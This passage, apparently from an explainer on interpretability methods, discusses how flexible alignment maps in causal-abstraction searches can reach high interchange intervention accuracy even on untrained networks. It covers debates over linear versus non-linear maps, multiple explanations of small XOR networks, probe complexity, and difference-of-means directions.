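The study also tested Pythia language models (2023) with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing between two names, with the order of the names as the variable. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task, but reversible maps in the middle layer reached a perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. Among the fully trained models, the IIA was lower for the two smallest. The study suggests that small models degrade late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to reach.

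For the largest model, the study repeated the search at several points in training. The model itself began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps.

| Map | When IIA was close to perfect |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | at every step, including before training |
| Reversible, 4 layers | at most steps, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | only later in training |
| Orthogonal | only in the fully trained model |

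An untrained model cannot complete these sentences, so the map must be doing the task. The model's random layers preserve the names and their order in some form, and the map can learn to turn this information into an activation from which the remaining layers happen to produce the right name.

A further test supports this reading. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, IIA on the test sentences was low. The main experiment did not expose this problem because its held-out sentences could share names with the training sentences, so the map could learn which activation produces which name. By contrast, the linear direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream worked on new names.

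### What a linear restriction adds and assumes

These results favour restricting the map. With an orthogonal map, IIA was high for the trained 410-million-parameter model but not for the untrained one, and it rose roughly as the model's accuracy rose. With an eight-layer reversible map, IIA was the same before and after training, so it gave no information about what the model had learned.

But we then rely on the assumption that networks carry variables linearly when we conclude from a linear map's high IIA that the network carries the variable. If this assumption is wrong for some variable, a linear search can miss that variable, and a more flexible search can succeed whether or not the network carries it. The paper calls this the non-linear representation dilemma.

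The carry digit in addition, which DAS mostly failed to find, may be such a case. If a non-linear map succeeds there, it may have either found the carry digit or computed it from the other digits.

We also can't use IIA to test the assumption itself without some further argument. The paper notes that the linear hypothesis looks attractive because linear maps followed the model's accuracy so closely in its comparison on Pythia, but it cannot justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes reached an IIA above the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task. As with Alpaca, though, some swaps may just have corrected the model's mistakes.

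A linear map can still have too much freedom. DAS succeeded with a single direction in Makelov and colleagues' random layer, and it also succeeded on *CausalGym*'s control tasks, which use arbitrary words. Restricting the map to rotations rules out lists of answers like the one for *W* but still allows dormant directions.

### Which maps may count as implementation

In a similar dispute about physical objects, the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that implementing a computation is trivial under a loose enough definition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument. The paper holds that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. It accepts that if the class contains every invertible map, a network implements any algorithm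 that meets the theorem's conditions.

They accept this result. Even a contrived map shows, in principle, how to intervene on the network to get every outcome that the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. An explanation should also help us predict what the network will do after further training or on untested inputs, since a test set is only a small sample of the task that researchers have in mind.

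One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes whether the left pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never separately computes whether the right pair matches. If we write "match" and the answer "true" as 1, and their opposites as −1, the missing variable is the product of the two values that the circuit computes. A nonlinear invertible map can therefore recover it, so the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that checks each pair separately. If the map must be linear, the circuit doesn't count, because no swap of a linear subspace would give the right answer for every pair of inputs.

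The difference affects how well we expect a learner to handle new objects. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves this task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and then sees arrows in place of the faces. A child who compares each pair separately only has to recognise whether the two arrows match, and can keep the rest of the procedure. We have no particular reason to expect success with arrows if the child instead computes the answer from all four objects at once.

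Linear maps can be defended without appealing to their simplicity. Most layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so the next layer can read a variable from a linear subspace in one step. If we need a deep reversible network to recover a variable, the model itself may never recover it. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on new variants of a task. One such variant might ask whether a price lies in a range, but give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

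They add that no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable non-linearly. The circle of weekdays still fits in a linear subspace, and the concentric layers occurred in small recurrent networks. However, this absence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most searches have used linear tools, which would not find such a variable, and a success with a flexible map would not establish that one exists.

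In the experiments, reversible networks failed to learn the theorem's maps only for the algorithm that stores the first object. For the other two equality algorithms and the name task, they learned maps with high or perfect IIA. These results do not fit the reply's description of the maps as so hard to find that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them.

### Many explanations of one small network

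Even a very restricted map may not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of *p* and *q* is true. The network was small enough that they could go through groups of neurons and the ways of dividing their activations into two values, 0 and 1, instead of learning a rotation.

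They worked in two directions, first starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables. Many algorithms compute XOR. One computes "*p* or *q*" and "*p* and *q*", and returns true if the first holds without the second. Another computes "*p* without *q*" and "*q* without *p*", and returns true if either holds. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm, counting only matches that were not contained in a larger one.

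In the second direction, they started from the network and found 85 parts that could each compute XOR alone. On average, each part allowed 535.8 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network. The table gives the medians for networks in which at least one explanation was found.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Matches with a perfect IIA | Readings of parts that compute the function |
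|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one reading in the second sense.

These figures are partly due to the simplicity of the task. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there are few swaps that can distinguish one algorithm from another. When they trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 parts of the last few layers that could each perform the function of those layers. A language model has far more inputs to constrain an explanation, but also far more neurons, and enumerating the explanations is impossible at that scale.

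A network can store a variable twice, so two locations for the same algorithm are not necessarily rival explanations, but the count also treats them that way. The finding that two different algorithms passed the same test perfectly is more serious, because they imply different intermediate computations in the network.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. If an explanation only has to predict and control the network, several can be equally good, just as two formulations of classical mechanics give the same predictions. Readers who want a single explanation need stricter tests than IIA, such as requiring a reason for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in these experiments.

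### The earlier debate about probes

Researchers had already faced this problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable from activations. A powerful probe can compute a variable that the network has not computed. For example, if *Z* is the product of two entries of an activation, a non-linear probe can multiply them and predict *Z* perfectly, even if no later layer multiplies them. A linear probe cannot multiply them, but it would also miss *Z* in a network that does use the product.

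*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists several attempts to settle how powerful a probe should be, but none succeeded. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for how much a probe could memorise, an approach that *CausalGym* later adapted for interventions. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) combined the two in a single measure, description length.

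If a probe is too powerful, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network has computed a variable. An alignment map can do more than a probe, because it reads an activation and also determines what goes back into the network. A map that is too powerful can therefore produce the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain. The question of how much freedom to allow applies to interventions too, although they seemed to avoid it by testing whether later layers use the information.

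Researchers can still use the old remedies of running the search with several maps of increasing flexibility and repeating each search on an untrained copy of the network. For the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map's perfect score is uninformative by itself. But simpler and simpler maps succeeded as training went on, which reflects a change in the model.

### A direction with almost nothing to adjust

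A difference of means largely avoids this problem. Its calculation does not use the output, so it cannot store a list of answers. A researcher can still try many layers and token positions and report the best result, but that means choosing among perhaps a few hundred options rather than searching over thousands of continuous numbers. If the pairs rule out confounds, a high IIA along **d** is therefore stronger evidence than the same IIA along a direction that DAS learned.

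The lack of freedom also limits what a difference of means can find. In the two-neuron network, inputs with *W* true and inputs with *W* false have the same average activation, so **d** is zero. This is correct, because the network does not compute *W*. But **d** was also zero in the earlier example of a product of two entries, which a later layer might well compute and use, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from a zero difference of means.
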